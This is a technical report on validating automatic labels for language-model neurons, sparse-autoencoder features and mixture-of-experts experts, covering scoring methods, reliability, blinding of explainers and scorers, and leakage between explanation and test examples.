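# Validating Automatic Labels for Neurons, Features and Experts: Blinding, Leakage and Scoring

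## What an automatic label is and what it claims

An automatic label is a short description, in ordinary language, that one language model writes for an internal part of another. Typical examples are "names of places or locations" and "financial terms related to credit ratings", both from Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page, part of a public directory of such labels. A language model's internals are a very large collection of unnamed numbers, so people use labels to search them and to decide which parts to inspect, edit or amplify.

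In this report, the subject model is the model under study, and a unit is any part of it that receives a label. The explainer is the language model that writes the label. The scorer is the language model that uses the label to predict what the unit will do, and its predictions are then graded.

### Neurons, features and experts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes its result to the next layer. A neuron is one position in such a list. Researchers say a neuron fires on a token when its activation there is high, and they call a text on which it fires an activating example.

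Neurons would be the obvious things to label if each stood for one concept. On the view that has guided most of this work, few do: a typical neuron is polysemantic, which means that it fires in several unrelated contexts, and no short sentence fits all of them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the subject model's activations from a few active parts at a time. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained at OpenAI, the two steps are

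z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Here x is the list of activations for one token and z is a much longer list. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, and training reduces the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. Each entry of z corresponds to one SAE feature. The matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction, the pattern of activations it contributes when active. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to only one subject because it is active so rarely.

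Experts are much larger units. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many parallel sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), who automatically labelled hundreds of experts in *The Expert Strikes Back*, report that Mixtral-8x7B uses a quarter of its experts on each token and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 6%. An expert contains many neurons, so it has no single activation. The router's choice is a poor substitute, because a chosen expert may still output almost nothing. Herbst and colleagues therefore looked at what an expert adds to the model's running state. Researchers have to define "active" before a label for an expert can be right or wrong, a question that hardly comes up for neurons and SAE features.

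There are far too many units to label by hand. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, and the largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has 16 million features. At a minute each, one person would need about two and a half working years to label the neurons and more than 130 to label the features. When the open-source research group EleutherAI compared human and machine labels in 2024, its human labeller covered 35 features and the models covered 350. The group estimated that automatically labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model would cost about $1,300.

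### From activating examples to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the standard loop, using GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a cheaper version, which EleutherAI built into its delphi library. Neuronpedia, whose search covers 50 million units, runs versions of both.

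The loop starts by running the subject model on a large body of text and recording where each unit fires and how strongly. For each neuron, the OpenAI team ran 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated it most, according to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024). Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text and took 40 activating examples per feature, each 32 tokens long. They found that an explainer given only the strongest examples writes concise, specific labels that miss much of the feature's weaker activity, while examples from the whole range tend to produce labels that are too broad.

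The examples then go to the explainer with their activation values. OpenAI's prompt put each token on its own line with its activation beside it. In delphi, the prompt keeps the passage whole, puts delimiters around the active tokens and lists their strengths afterwards. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a feature fired in passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer's output, which is the label, was a sentence about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal.

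Next, the scorer receives the label and some texts, without the activations, and predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token. The last step compares these predictions with the real activations. OpenAI's method grades the label by the correlation between the two, called the simulation score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Two other tests, detection and fuzzing, take less compute because the scorer gives only yes-or-no answers, about whole texts in detection and about marked tokens in fuzzing.

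OpenAI reported in 2023 that the vast majority of the first labels scored poorly by this standard, though more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. Different explainers can also give the same unit different labels. For one feature of Google's Gemma-2B, Neuronpedia stores the label "names of places or locations" from GPT-4o and a label about economic agreements or negotiations from GPT-4o-mini. Either label might score decently on some sample of text, but it is harder to say whether either is true, partly because it isn't obvious what such a phrase claims.

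### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose an SAE feature fires on the word "stop" only when "don't" or "won't" comes before it. The explainer receives a page of activating examples, each with "stop" highlighted, and outputs the label "the word stop".

The case comes from a real "don't stop" neuron that Leo Gao of the OpenAI team found during the 2023 project. Gao was the first on the team to notice that the labels were too broad. Gao and colleagues later reported that the neuron received a high score with a label covering every "stop". EleutherAI's researchers adapted the case to SAE features, in the version with "don't" and "won't".

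A reader could take the label "the word stop" to mean that the feature fires on every "stop", that it fires only on "stop", or that amplifying it makes the model write about stopping. This feature fires only on "stop", but not on every "stop", and its effect on the output is unknown.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, gave the two claims about inputs an exact form. They treat a label as the name of a set of strings. The label is correct if the unit's activation is above zero on exactly the strings in that set. Precision is then the share of the strings in the set on which the unit fires, and recall is the share of the strings on which the unit fires that belong to the set. (Even fixing the set takes some decisions. Does "years between 2000 and 2003" include 2003? Huang and colleagues decided that it does.)

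The label "the word stop" has perfect recall because every text that activates the feature contains the word, but its precision is poor because the feature does not activate on "stop the car" or "bus stop". EleutherAI's researchers point out that a label can also be too narrow. "The word stop after don't" has perfect precision because the feature activates on every such phrase, but its recall is low because it leaves out "won't stop", which also activates the feature.

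Suppose somebody tests this narrower label by writing fifty sentences that contain "don't stop", and the feature fires on all fifty. This is good evidence that the feature fires on the inputs the label names, but no evidence that it fires only on those inputs, because none of the fifty sentences could reveal that it also fires on "won't stop". To find that gap, the tester has to collect texts on which the feature fires and check whether the label covers them.

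The explainer's prompt has the reverse weakness. It typically contains only texts on which the unit fires, so it includes no "stop" that does not activate the feature, and the label "the word stop" fits everything the explainer has seen. The scoring step in OpenAI's method would probably miss this mistake. The scorer worked on ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. For this feature, the top five would all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", and the five random passages would rarely contain "stop" at all. A scorer with the over-broad label would therefore make much the same predictions as one with the exact label, and the two labels would get about the same grade. Gao and colleagues expected this kind of failure to become more severe as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

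Claims about output need a different kind of evidence. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The label "full stops" fits both possibilities. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and observe the effect on the model's output.

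Researchers who have made such changes often find that the inputs that activate a unit don't match its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in Google's Gemma-2 that fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no noticeable effect, while amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Another feature promotes the word "hair", although "hair" was not among the tokens that activated it most strongly. Amplified to a suitable strength, it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Of the 6,800 features sampled from two sizes of Gemma-2, few scored high both on matching their inputs and on driving the output. The output score is based only on the 20 vocabulary tokens closest to a feature's direction, so a feature with a subtler effect would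 seem to have none. Even so, it is risky to infer a feature's effect from the texts that activate it.

Sometimes a feature makes sense only when we consider both what activates it and how it affects the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model's output turned towards war. They interpret the feature as promoting "war" in settings such as trade wars and bidding wars. An explainer that saw only the activating examples would write a label about finance, and a good scorer would probably give that label a high score.

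### Scores that repeat and scores that measure

A score is reliable if it stays about the same when somebody repeats the measurement and changes only things that shouldn't matter, such as which texts the software sampled. It is valid if it measures what it should, which here is whether the label is true in the sense its user needs. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied only reliability in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* and treated it as a precondition for any argument about validity.

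That precondition often fails. They drew fresh samples of activating examples for the same features and computed the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that every feature keeps its score. For simulation scores on two subject models, they got −0.02 and −0.05, so a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on the next. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. The average over all features barely changed, so anyone who looked only at averages would have missed the problem.

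A reliable score can still be invalid. The label "the word stop" would probably score well on repeated samples, because hardly any sample would contain the ordinary uses of "stop" that refute it. Validity also depends on which claim is being tested. A fuzzing score may be a fair measure of whether a label picks out the right tokens and still be useless for predicting what amplifying the feature will do. Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and a score for how well a label predicts the effects of an intervention, though each feature had a separate label for each test.

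Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a starker case in the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In most of the activating examples, the feature peaked on the middle token. Chen applied a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. The stored runs did not record the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. It would give the same answers for any label, including one that belongs to a different feature. Chen saw no sign that the language models were using this shortcut, but only 16 items per scorer could have revealed it.

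## Keeping the explainer blind to the hypothesis

Suppose a team wants to find features related to deception. They run the subject model on lies and on honest statements, pick the feature whose activation differs most between the two, and ask the explainer what this deception-related feature responds to. But many of the lies came from courtroom dramas, and the feature responds to courtroom speech. "Courtroom testimony" would describe its activating examples well, but the prompt steers the explainer toward "deceptive statements", which fits them less well but isn't absurd.

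Blinding here would mean removing the word "deception" from the prompt. More generally, it means withholding from the explainer, the scorer or a human judge any information that could steer the answer towards the expected one. Drug trials hide who received the drug for the same reason.

### Whom to blind, and to what

The explainer should know neither the researcher's hypothesis nor how the researcher selected the unit. A prompt that omits the hypothesis can still reveal the selection method through its examples. If a team selects a feature using a collection of lies and takes all its activating examples from that collection, every example will be a lie, whatever the feature responds to. Drawing examples from general text avoids this. A team that took neither precaution could still discover the mistake by testing texts that separate lying from testimony. A feature that responds to testimony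 would fire on honest testimony but not on a lie told at breakfast. The mistake might also show up across many features, because labels for features selected with the same contrast would keep repeating that contrast's words.

The scorer should see the label and the test texts, but not the evidence from which the explainer wrote the label. Otherwise it can compare the test texts with that evidence and answer correctly even when the label is bad. If this happens, the score hardly falls when somebody swaps in a label from another unit. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses both a blinded and an unblinded test. Its system, InterpAgent, uses language-model agents to find and label features, then ranks the candidate labels on seven measures. One is a detection test, in which the scorer gets activating and non-activating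 texts in shuffled order, without the answers. In another, a language model reads the label next to up to ten texts identified as activating and rates the fit from 0 to 10. Even an over-broad label such as "the word stop" would do very well on the second test.

Human judges should not know which method wrote a label. A judge who knows which method is new may grade its vague labels generously and inflate its lead. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) hid this information in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, which tests HyVE, an agent that explains the parts of a circuit (a sub-network that carries out one task). Four versions of HyVE, each running on a different language model, explained the same 17 parts. Two people graded the explanations in random order, without knowing which version wrote each one. Their agreement on the descriptions,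 corrected for chance, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that they understood the grading rules in the same way, but it doesn't show whether knowing the names would have changed the grades. Hiding the names may also not be enough, because a judge will soon recognise a method that always writes long labels.

Judges can also lose their independence by seeing a machine's answer first. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts saw GPT-4o's suggestions while sorting SAE features into categories. They agreed on 84.2% of the features, but some of that agreement may come from reading the same suggestions.

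### How a prompt gives the answer away

Some researchers avoid the problem by not using a prompt. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), which labels features of an image generator, notes that the instructions given to a language model may bias or limit the labels it produces. The paper instead matches features to outlined objects in the images, and gives a feature an object's name only if the two overlap enough. Text features rarely come with such outlines, so most people who label them still have to write a prompt.

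The crudest mistake is to name the category the researcher used to select the unit, as the deception team did. The answer format can also suggest a category. InterpAgent's prompt has a field for the language a feature is specific to, along with a description. For one feature, the initial label was about medical research terms. The four refined labels were about pharmacology and geometry, and three also mentioned word forms in Spanish, one of the languages the system can search for. All four ranked below the initial label. The feature may respond to some Spanish text, but it is just as possible that the prompt suggested Spanish to the explainer. Only a run without the language field could distinguish between these explanations.

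A prompt that refers to "the role" of a unit implies that the unit has exactly one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, in the small model Pythia-160M. An earlier paper had called it a "previous-token head", but on 150 general texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An explainer that may give only one role cannot also describe the other 58%. InterpAgent handles this reasonably by keeping several hypotheses. If two clearly different ones have similar support, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic. Allowing several roles matters even more in prompts for experts, since each expert contains many neurons.

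Other prompts don't let the explainer answer that a unit has no pattern. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) instructs its explainer to "describe what kind of content or pattern triggers this feature" and to be "specific and informative". A language model given these instructions and a page of unrelated texts will probably find a theme anyway. The guidelines in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* are better here because they allow the answer "Uncategorized" when the evidence supports no single interpretation. However, they also require choosing the dominant category when several apply, so the label for a feature with two roles still omits one. If the researcher averages scores over labelled units only, a method can also raise its average by declining to label the hard ones, so the share of declined units has to appear next to the score.

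Output tokens are a harder case because they are real evidence. Some prompts list the vocabulary tokens that a unit promotes as well as the texts that activate it. The business feature that promotes "war" made sense only when both were considered. But the two often don't match, and an explainer that sees both in one prompt may invent a story to connect them. If a feature fires on recipes and the tokens closest to its direction include "poison", the label "food safety warnings" sounds plausible even if no activating text contains a warning. A reader can catch this by checking whether the label's main idea appears in the activating texts. It's safer to write two labels from separate prompts, one for what activates the unit and one for what it promotes.

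### What explainers are told in practice

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what predicts an outcome, such as which headlines get clicks or which party a speech in Congress comes from. The method separates selecting features from explaining them. It trains an SAE on numerical summaries of whole texts, then uses a regression to pick the features that best predict the outcome. A language model writes labels only after this selection. GPT-4o receives ten texts that activate the feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and looks for a concept present in the first group and absent from the second. The prompt begins by describing the task as finding out what makes a neuron fire.

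Movva and colleagues describe giving the explainer examples sorted by activation. The outcomes, such as clicks and party membership, were used earlier, in the regression. The explainer can't easily tailor its label to the outcome, because the examples don't show which texts had which outcome. The blinding is incomplete, since an explainer that reads twenty restaurant reviews can guess that the researchers are interested in ratings.

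HypoGeniC, one of the comparison methods, shows what can happen without this separation. It gives a language model a description of the task and examples with their outcomes, then prompts it directly for hypotheses. On restaurant reviews, one of its hypotheses was that the text "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". This hypothesis alone explained 67% of the variance in star ratings, more than any single hypothesis from HypotheSAEs, but it adds little beyond the fact that unhappy customers give low ratings. HypoGeniC doesn't label internal units, but an explainer that knows a feature's category could likewise succeed with an uninformative label that only restates the category.

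The researcher's expectations can also enter HypotheSAEs through the choice of examples shown to the explainer. Movva and colleagues found that the strongest examples led to overly specific labels on small datasets, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that fires on European leaders in general. For Wikipedia articles, they therefore chose the range of activation strengths so that the labels came out about as specific as the dataset's topics. They then scored the labels by how well they recovered those topics. They disclose this choice and call it a judgment call, but it let knowledge of the topics shape the explainer's evidence even though the explainer never saw them.

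In InterpAgent, one agent looks for features whose activations differ between groups of prompts, such as prompts in French and prompts in other languages, and another agent explains them. According to the explaining agent's printed instructions, before it writes any hypothesis, a language model looks at the activating examples and promoted tokens and decides whether the feature relates to any of the topics under study. If it doesn't, the agent stops. The agent also checks its first hypothesis against the topics and stops if they don't match. When no activating examples are available from Neuronpedia, it bases the first hypothesis on the statistics used to select the feature.

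This filter is practical, since a user who asked for French features has no use for a careful label of something else. But it also means that agreement between labels and categories is nearly worthless as evidence that the selection worked. The rejected features are more informative, and the agent's instructions require it to save a record of each one. A reader of labels from such a pipeline should ask how many features were rejected. At an earlier stage, a language model screened the selected candidates for specificity and relevance and kept 30 of 753 for Germanic languages and 6 of 3,394 for Semitic ones.

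Khan and colleagues ask their agent to assign each part of a circuit one of five roles, such as "aggregator" or "router", but deliberately withhold the list until the agent has formed and tested its hypotheses. They expected that showing the list earlier would bring the agent's descriptions closer to it and limit the agent's reasoning to those roles.

A brief literature search found no experiment in which blinded and unblinded explainers label the same units, though one may exist, so it is unclear how much difference blinding makes. In tests of HypotheSAEs on real data, 45 of its 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any other method. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blinding, because the methods differ in much more than what the explainer knows.

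Leaving the hypothesis out of the prompt may also fail to blind the explainer, because a language model may already know the answer. Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 could reproduce published explanations of six circuits. It did fairly well, but the model showed signs of having memorised at least one analysis and could infer others from superficial cues. For this reason, Khan and colleagues left a famous circuit out of their benchmark. Few SAE features are famous enough to have been memorised, so guessing is probably the larger danger with them.

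The appendix to *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model's behaviour in four cases where an interpretability tool had identified the cause, but leaves the cause out. It then measures how often a language model names the cause in its first three guesses. This test would be easy to adapt to labels by sending the explainer its usual prompt without the activating examples. If the explainer still names the category, the prompt gives away the hypothesis.

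### Agents that choose their own tests

An agent that designs experiments will soon form its own hypothesis, even if its prompt is neutral. It then risks testing only cases where it expects that hypothesis to hold.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency in language models with a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule, and proposes further triples to find the rule. In Wason's version the rule was "increasing order", and people who suspected "even numbers" would propose 8, 10, 12, hear "yes", and grow more confident. In the new version, a model had 45 turns, and on each one it stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the rule. Each starting triple fitted four different rules, so the models could not find the right one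 without testing.

The study tested eight language models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for eleven runs in total. In every run, the model leaned towards confirmation, proposing between 1.4 and 7 tests that should succeed if its guess was right for every test that should fail. Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. One told the model to change some property of its last triple to the opposite. The other asked it to look for two complementary rules, so that a "no" for one was a "yes" for the other. The average rate of rule discovery rose from 42% to 56%.

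Those averages match only the six runs with reasoning in the study's results table. In the five runs without reasoning, average discovery rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt and fell to 13% with the second. Success is also easier in this study than in labelling, because a game counted as solved if any guess was right, even one the model later abandoned, whereas an agent that labels a feature has to settle on an answer.

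Jhaveri and colleagues did not test feature labelling, and how their result applies to it depends on whether the label is too narrow or too broad. Their rules were mostly broad, so a guess was likely to be too narrow, and confirming tests can't expose that mistake, as with the fifty "don't stop" sentences. But a label can also be too broad. If an agent believes the same feature fires on every "stop", a confirming test such as "bus stop" refutes the belief immediately. Since the agent doesn't know which mistake it has made, it needs both confirming and disconfirming tests.

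InterpAgent builds scepticism into its procedure, which seems more dependable than asking a model to be sceptical. For each hypothesis, it writes twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve matched texts that should not. The remaining weakness is that the same agent writes the second group. If its hypothesis is that the feature activates on "don't stop" and it chooses "don't wait" as the contrast, the feature will not activate and the agent will keep its hypothesis. Texts already known to activate the feature are a better source of evidence against the hypothesis.

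Letting an agent run its own experiments doesn't guarantee better explanations, either. Haklay and colleagues' agent listed three to five hypotheses in each round and made about 14 tool calls per component, yet it matched the published explanations about as well as a single pass over fixed evidence did, though memorised answers could have hidden a difference. Khan and colleagues found that their stronger models usually started from hypotheses that fitted the observations. Most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run, or hypotheses the agent never resolved.

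### A blinding protocol, and a way to measure its effect

It is fair to ask why the explainer needs blinding at all if the scoring is sound. A false label should fail its test no matter where it came from, and a hint might help the explainer notice something real. This would be a good argument if the tests were strict. But if most of the non-activating texts are random, "deceptive statements" and "courtroom testimony" may both pass, and the hint decides which one gets published. Blinding costs little by comparison. A reasonable protocol would be:

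1. Before any labelling, the researcher records the hypothesis and the selection rule, gives each selected unit a random code, and mixes in as many unselected units from the same layer.
2. The activating examples for all units come from the same general text, and the researcher fixes the range of activation strengths before seeing any labels.
3. Every unit gets the same prompt. It asks what the unit responds to, if anything, names no category, and accepts several patterns or "no clear pattern" as an answer. Promoted tokens go into a separate prompt.
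4. The researcher also runs the prompt without examples, to see what the explainer guesses.
5. The scorer receives only the label and new texts in shuffled order. (How to keep those texts separate from the explainer's examples is the subject of the next section.)
6. Human judges receive the labels of all methods in random order and a common format, without machine suggestions.
7. Nobody matches the codes to the selected units until the scores are final. The results include the units that the explainer declined and any that a filter removed.

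A researcher could test whether blinding the explainer matters by labelling the same units three times, with a true hypothesis, a false hypothesis and no hypothesis in the prompt. This requires units whose behaviour is already known. The circuits that Khan and colleagues used would work, because people built them from programs and can look up what each of the 163 parts does. SAE features that follow a simple, thoroughly checked rule would be closer to ordinary use. Each run would start a fresh session with the same examples, and only the sentence about the hypothesis would change.

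The false hypotheses need some care. If the prompt suggests that the "don't stop" feature responds to legal terms, almost any explainer will reject the idea. "The word stop" is a much better choice, because it is false and yet fits every activating example. An explainer might also arrive at it unaided, so the quantity of interest is a difference:

pull = P(label asserts the false hypothesis | false hypothesis in the prompt) − P(label asserts it | no hypothesis in the prompt).

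A grader who doesn't know which prompt produced each label decides whether the label asserts the false hypothesis. Suppose that, out of 200 units, 15% get a label that asserts it only when the prompt includes the false hint, and 5% only when the prompt doesn't. The hint then raises the error rate by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 16, so a few hundred units would be enough to detect an effect of that size.

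Comparing labels written with the true hypothesis to those written blind shows how much accuracy is lost by blinding. If the true hypothesis makes labels more accurate and the false one does no harm, the explainer is checking hints against the evidence, and there is a case for giving it more information. If it adopts true and false hypotheses about equally often, it is mostly copying them. The researcher should also score all three sets of labels as usual. If the labels written under a false hint are less accurate but score just as well, the scoring can't be relied on to catch this kind of error.

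## Keeping test examples apart from the examples the explainer saw

Suppose a feature fires on all kinds of severe weather, but half of the examples in the explainer's prompt come from one article about a hurricane in Florida. The explainer labels the feature "hurricanes in Florida". If the test uses more passages from the same article, this label will score well, even though it would miss a blizzard in Ontario.

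Testing a label on examples the explainer has already seen is a form of leakage, which means any route by which the right answers to a test reach the explainer or scorer other than through a correct label. The explainer sees these examples marked with their activations, which are the answers to the test. Testing on them can show that the label fits the evidence it was based on, but not that it holds for other examples.

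### How examples leak into the test

Using the same passage to write a label and to test it is an obvious mistake. Near-duplicates do almost as much harm and are harder to find. They are common in web text, which is full of copied news stories, licences and cookie notices, and a search for identical strings won't match two notices that differ only in the company's name. If a feature fires only on one such notice, removing the copies may leave nothing to test its label on. The label may still be right, but fifty copies of the notice should count as only one test item.

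Passages from the same document share names, a subject and an author's habits even when no sentence repeats. The usual software increases this overlap by cutting a passage around each token on which the unit fires, so a unit that fires twice in one sentence yields two nearly identical passages. A random split may then put one among the explainer's examples and the other in the test set. Assigning each document to one set before cutting passages avoids this.

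Shared sources inflate some scores more than others. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audits detectors that judge whether a case violates a rule. In its data, 68% of the test cases shared a rule with a training case. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random violating case above a random compliant one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Restricting the test to cases with unseen rules barely changed the overall AUROC, from 0.956 to 0.962. The figure fell in only one domain, foundational rights, from 0.909 to 0.731. Because nearly 85% of that domain's cases shared a rule with training, only 31 cases were left for measuring the effect of the overlap. A rough 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 0.55 to 0.91, so the drop could be mostly noise.

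Even new test examples can resemble the explainer's too closely if both sets contain only the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues avoided this by scoring each label on 100 activating examples, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, plus 100 non-activating ones. Labels written from the strongest examples were better at ruling out non-activating texts but covered weaker activations poorly, which a test on the strongest examples alone would have hidden.

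Revising a label can contaminate a clean test. Bills and colleagues raised their scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, then revising the labels based on the neuron's activations on them. This is good practice as long as the counterexamples stay out of the final score. If a researcher keeps revising a label until it passes the test items, those items have become explanation examples.

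Picking the best of several labels by their test scores also inflates the reported score, even if nobody rewrites them. Suppose ten candidate labels all have a true accuracy of 0.70, and a researcher tests each on the same 100 items and publishes the winner. If the labels' errors are independent, the winner will score about 0.77 on average, and the extra 0.07 is luck. Labels for the same unit tend to fail on the same items, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the only way to remove it is to test the winner on new items.

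### The repeated seed in delphi

According to delphi's documentation, the library's sampler divides passages into a training set for writing labels and a testing set for evaluating them. In October 2026, Chen reported that for every feature examined, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples, although most users would take the documentation to mean that the two sets don't overlap.

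The overlap comes from the seed, the starting number for a random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence of "random" choices. Delphi resets the generator to the same seed before drawing each set, so the second draw picks some of the same passages as the first. The overlap is only partial, probably because the two draws differ in size and their random choices stop matching. Using a different seed for the second draw would not fully fix this, since two independent draws from one pool can still share passages by chance. The sampler has to remove the explanation examples from the pool before it draws the test examples.

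Chen found the overlap while rebuilding the sampler for another analysis, and had not preregistered the check. I would normally discount such a finding somewhat, but the lack of preregistration matters little here.

Preregistration mainly guards against picking the most favourable of many possible analyses, and there are few ways to analyse a count of shared passages. Anyone can repeat the count by running the sampler and comparing the two lists.

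It is less clear how many published scores the overlap affects. Chen built the test items for 50 features with one version of the code, but Paulo and colleagues ran their experiments on an older branch, which needs its own check. The count also doesn't measure how much the overlap raised any score.

### How much overlap adds to a score

Let c be the share of test items that the explainer saw, a the accuracy on unseen items and s the accuracy on seen ones. Then

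reported accuracy = (1 − c)·a + c·s,

and the inflation is c·(s − a). Suppose a fifth of the items are answered perfectly because the label was fitted to them, and the true accuracy is 0.70. The reported figure is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76.

This is close to a worst case for delphi. A one-sentence label can't record the details of 40 passages, so accuracy on the passages the explainer saw is probably well below 1. If it were 0.80, the reported figure would be 0.72. The shared passages are also all activating examples, because delphi shows its default explainer only those. In a test with equally many non-activating texts, the shared passages make up a tenth of the items, and even perfect answers on them would raise a balanced accuracy of 0.70 only to 0.73.

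A few extra points from shared items won't make a useless label look excellent, but they can change which of two methods scores higher. Suppose one method writes broad labels that score 0.75 on unseen items and 0.78 on seen ones, while another writes labels that fit their examples too closely and score 0.70 and 1.00. If the explainer saw a fifth of the test items, the first method scores 0.756 overall and the second 0.76, even though the second is worse on unseen items.

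Anyone who has the lists of examples can drop the shared items and score the rest. A reader who knows only the reported accuracy R and the fraction c of test items that are shared can calculate a lower limit for accuracy on the unseen items, (R − c)/(1 − c). If the reported accuracy is 0.80 and a fifth of the items are shared, accuracy on the unseen items is at least 0.75.

Researchers seldom have to disclose the overlap, however. The reporting checklist that van der Ben and colleagues propose covers the corpus, the selection of activating examples, the number of draws, the explainer and a measure of stability. It has no field for overlap, so researchers could complete it without disclosing that the explainer saw a fifth of the test items. Reporting how many passages and how many documents appear in both the test set and the explainer's examples would fill this gap.

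### Contamination through training

A model's training data can also contain the answers. In 2023, Bills and colleagues released GPT-4's labels for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, along with scoring passages and their activations. Any language model trained on web data since then may have been trained on this release, so a scorer tested on these neurons could be recalling the activations instead of predicting them from the label. Swapping in another neuron's label wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because the scorer may recall the activations only when it is given the correct label.

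Outsiders usually can't check whether a model's test examples were in its training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) argues that developers who publish test results should also release their training data or publish overlap statistics. Developers had done so for only 9 of the 30 models surveyed in the paper's conference version.

Chen ran into this problem with Jev, a commercial model whose training data are undisclosed. Jev predicted the activations of 400 of OpenAI's neurons better than GPT-4 had, but Chen could not rule out that Jev had trained on OpenAI's release. In a second test, Chen computed previously unpublished activations for 49 features of GPT-2 small, which Jev could not have trained on, and Jev's predictions correlated with them at 0.331. The texts came from a public collection, so Jev may have trained on those, but this is less of a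 concern because a passage alone doesn't show where a feature fires on it. The two tests used different units and texts, so comparing their scores can't show how much Jev had memorised, if anything.

Explainers can also pick up mistakes in training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. Their explainers receive a feature's direction instead of activating examples, and learn to reproduce its Neuronpedia label. Language models wrote these labels, though the paper calls them ground truth. If the label for the "don't stop" feature is "the word stop", training rewards the explainer for repeating the error.

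Li and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 features held out from training. A language model judged how closely each new label matched the stored one, and the explainer built on Llama-3.1-8B itself averaged 76 out of 100. This measure can't detect mistakes the explainer learned from the stored labels, because a copied mistake counts as a match. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, which suggests that many held-out features closely resembled features in the training set. Splitting features at random therefore has the same weakness as splitting passages from one article.

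The same explainer's labels had a slightly higher simulation score than the labels it was trained on, 45.1 against 43.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Training on many labels may average out some of their errors. But Li and colleagues had also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so the higher score may only reflect wording that both models learned from them. A scorer that wasn't trained on those labels would provide a better test.

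### Separate articles and swapped roles

Delisle and Tan (2026) use a cleaner design in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, although the paper addresses a different problem. They show that a few unusually large values inside language models distort the training of SAEs. They propose a correction and use labels to check whether it makes the features easier to describe.

Delisle and Tan took Wikipedia articles that the SAEs had not trained on and divided them into non-overlapping sets, with about 500,000 tokens for writing labels and another 500,000 for testing them. For each feature, the explainer saw up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The test used up to 50 activating examples from across the range and 50 random inactive ones, along with a harder set of inactive texts. They set the boundaries between the quarters using only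 the articles for writing labels, so the test articles did not influence them.

Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each wrote labels and tested the other's. A model that grades its own labels may apply a vague phrase as intended when another reader would not. Swapping the roles also shows whether a result depends on which model writes and which tests. For the 100 most important features of GPT-2, the correction raised AUROC from 0.470 to 0.727 when Qwen wrote the labels, but only from 0.665 to 0.715 when Mistral did, a gain about one-fifth as large. For five of the eight subject models, AUROC rose clearly whichever model wrote the labels.

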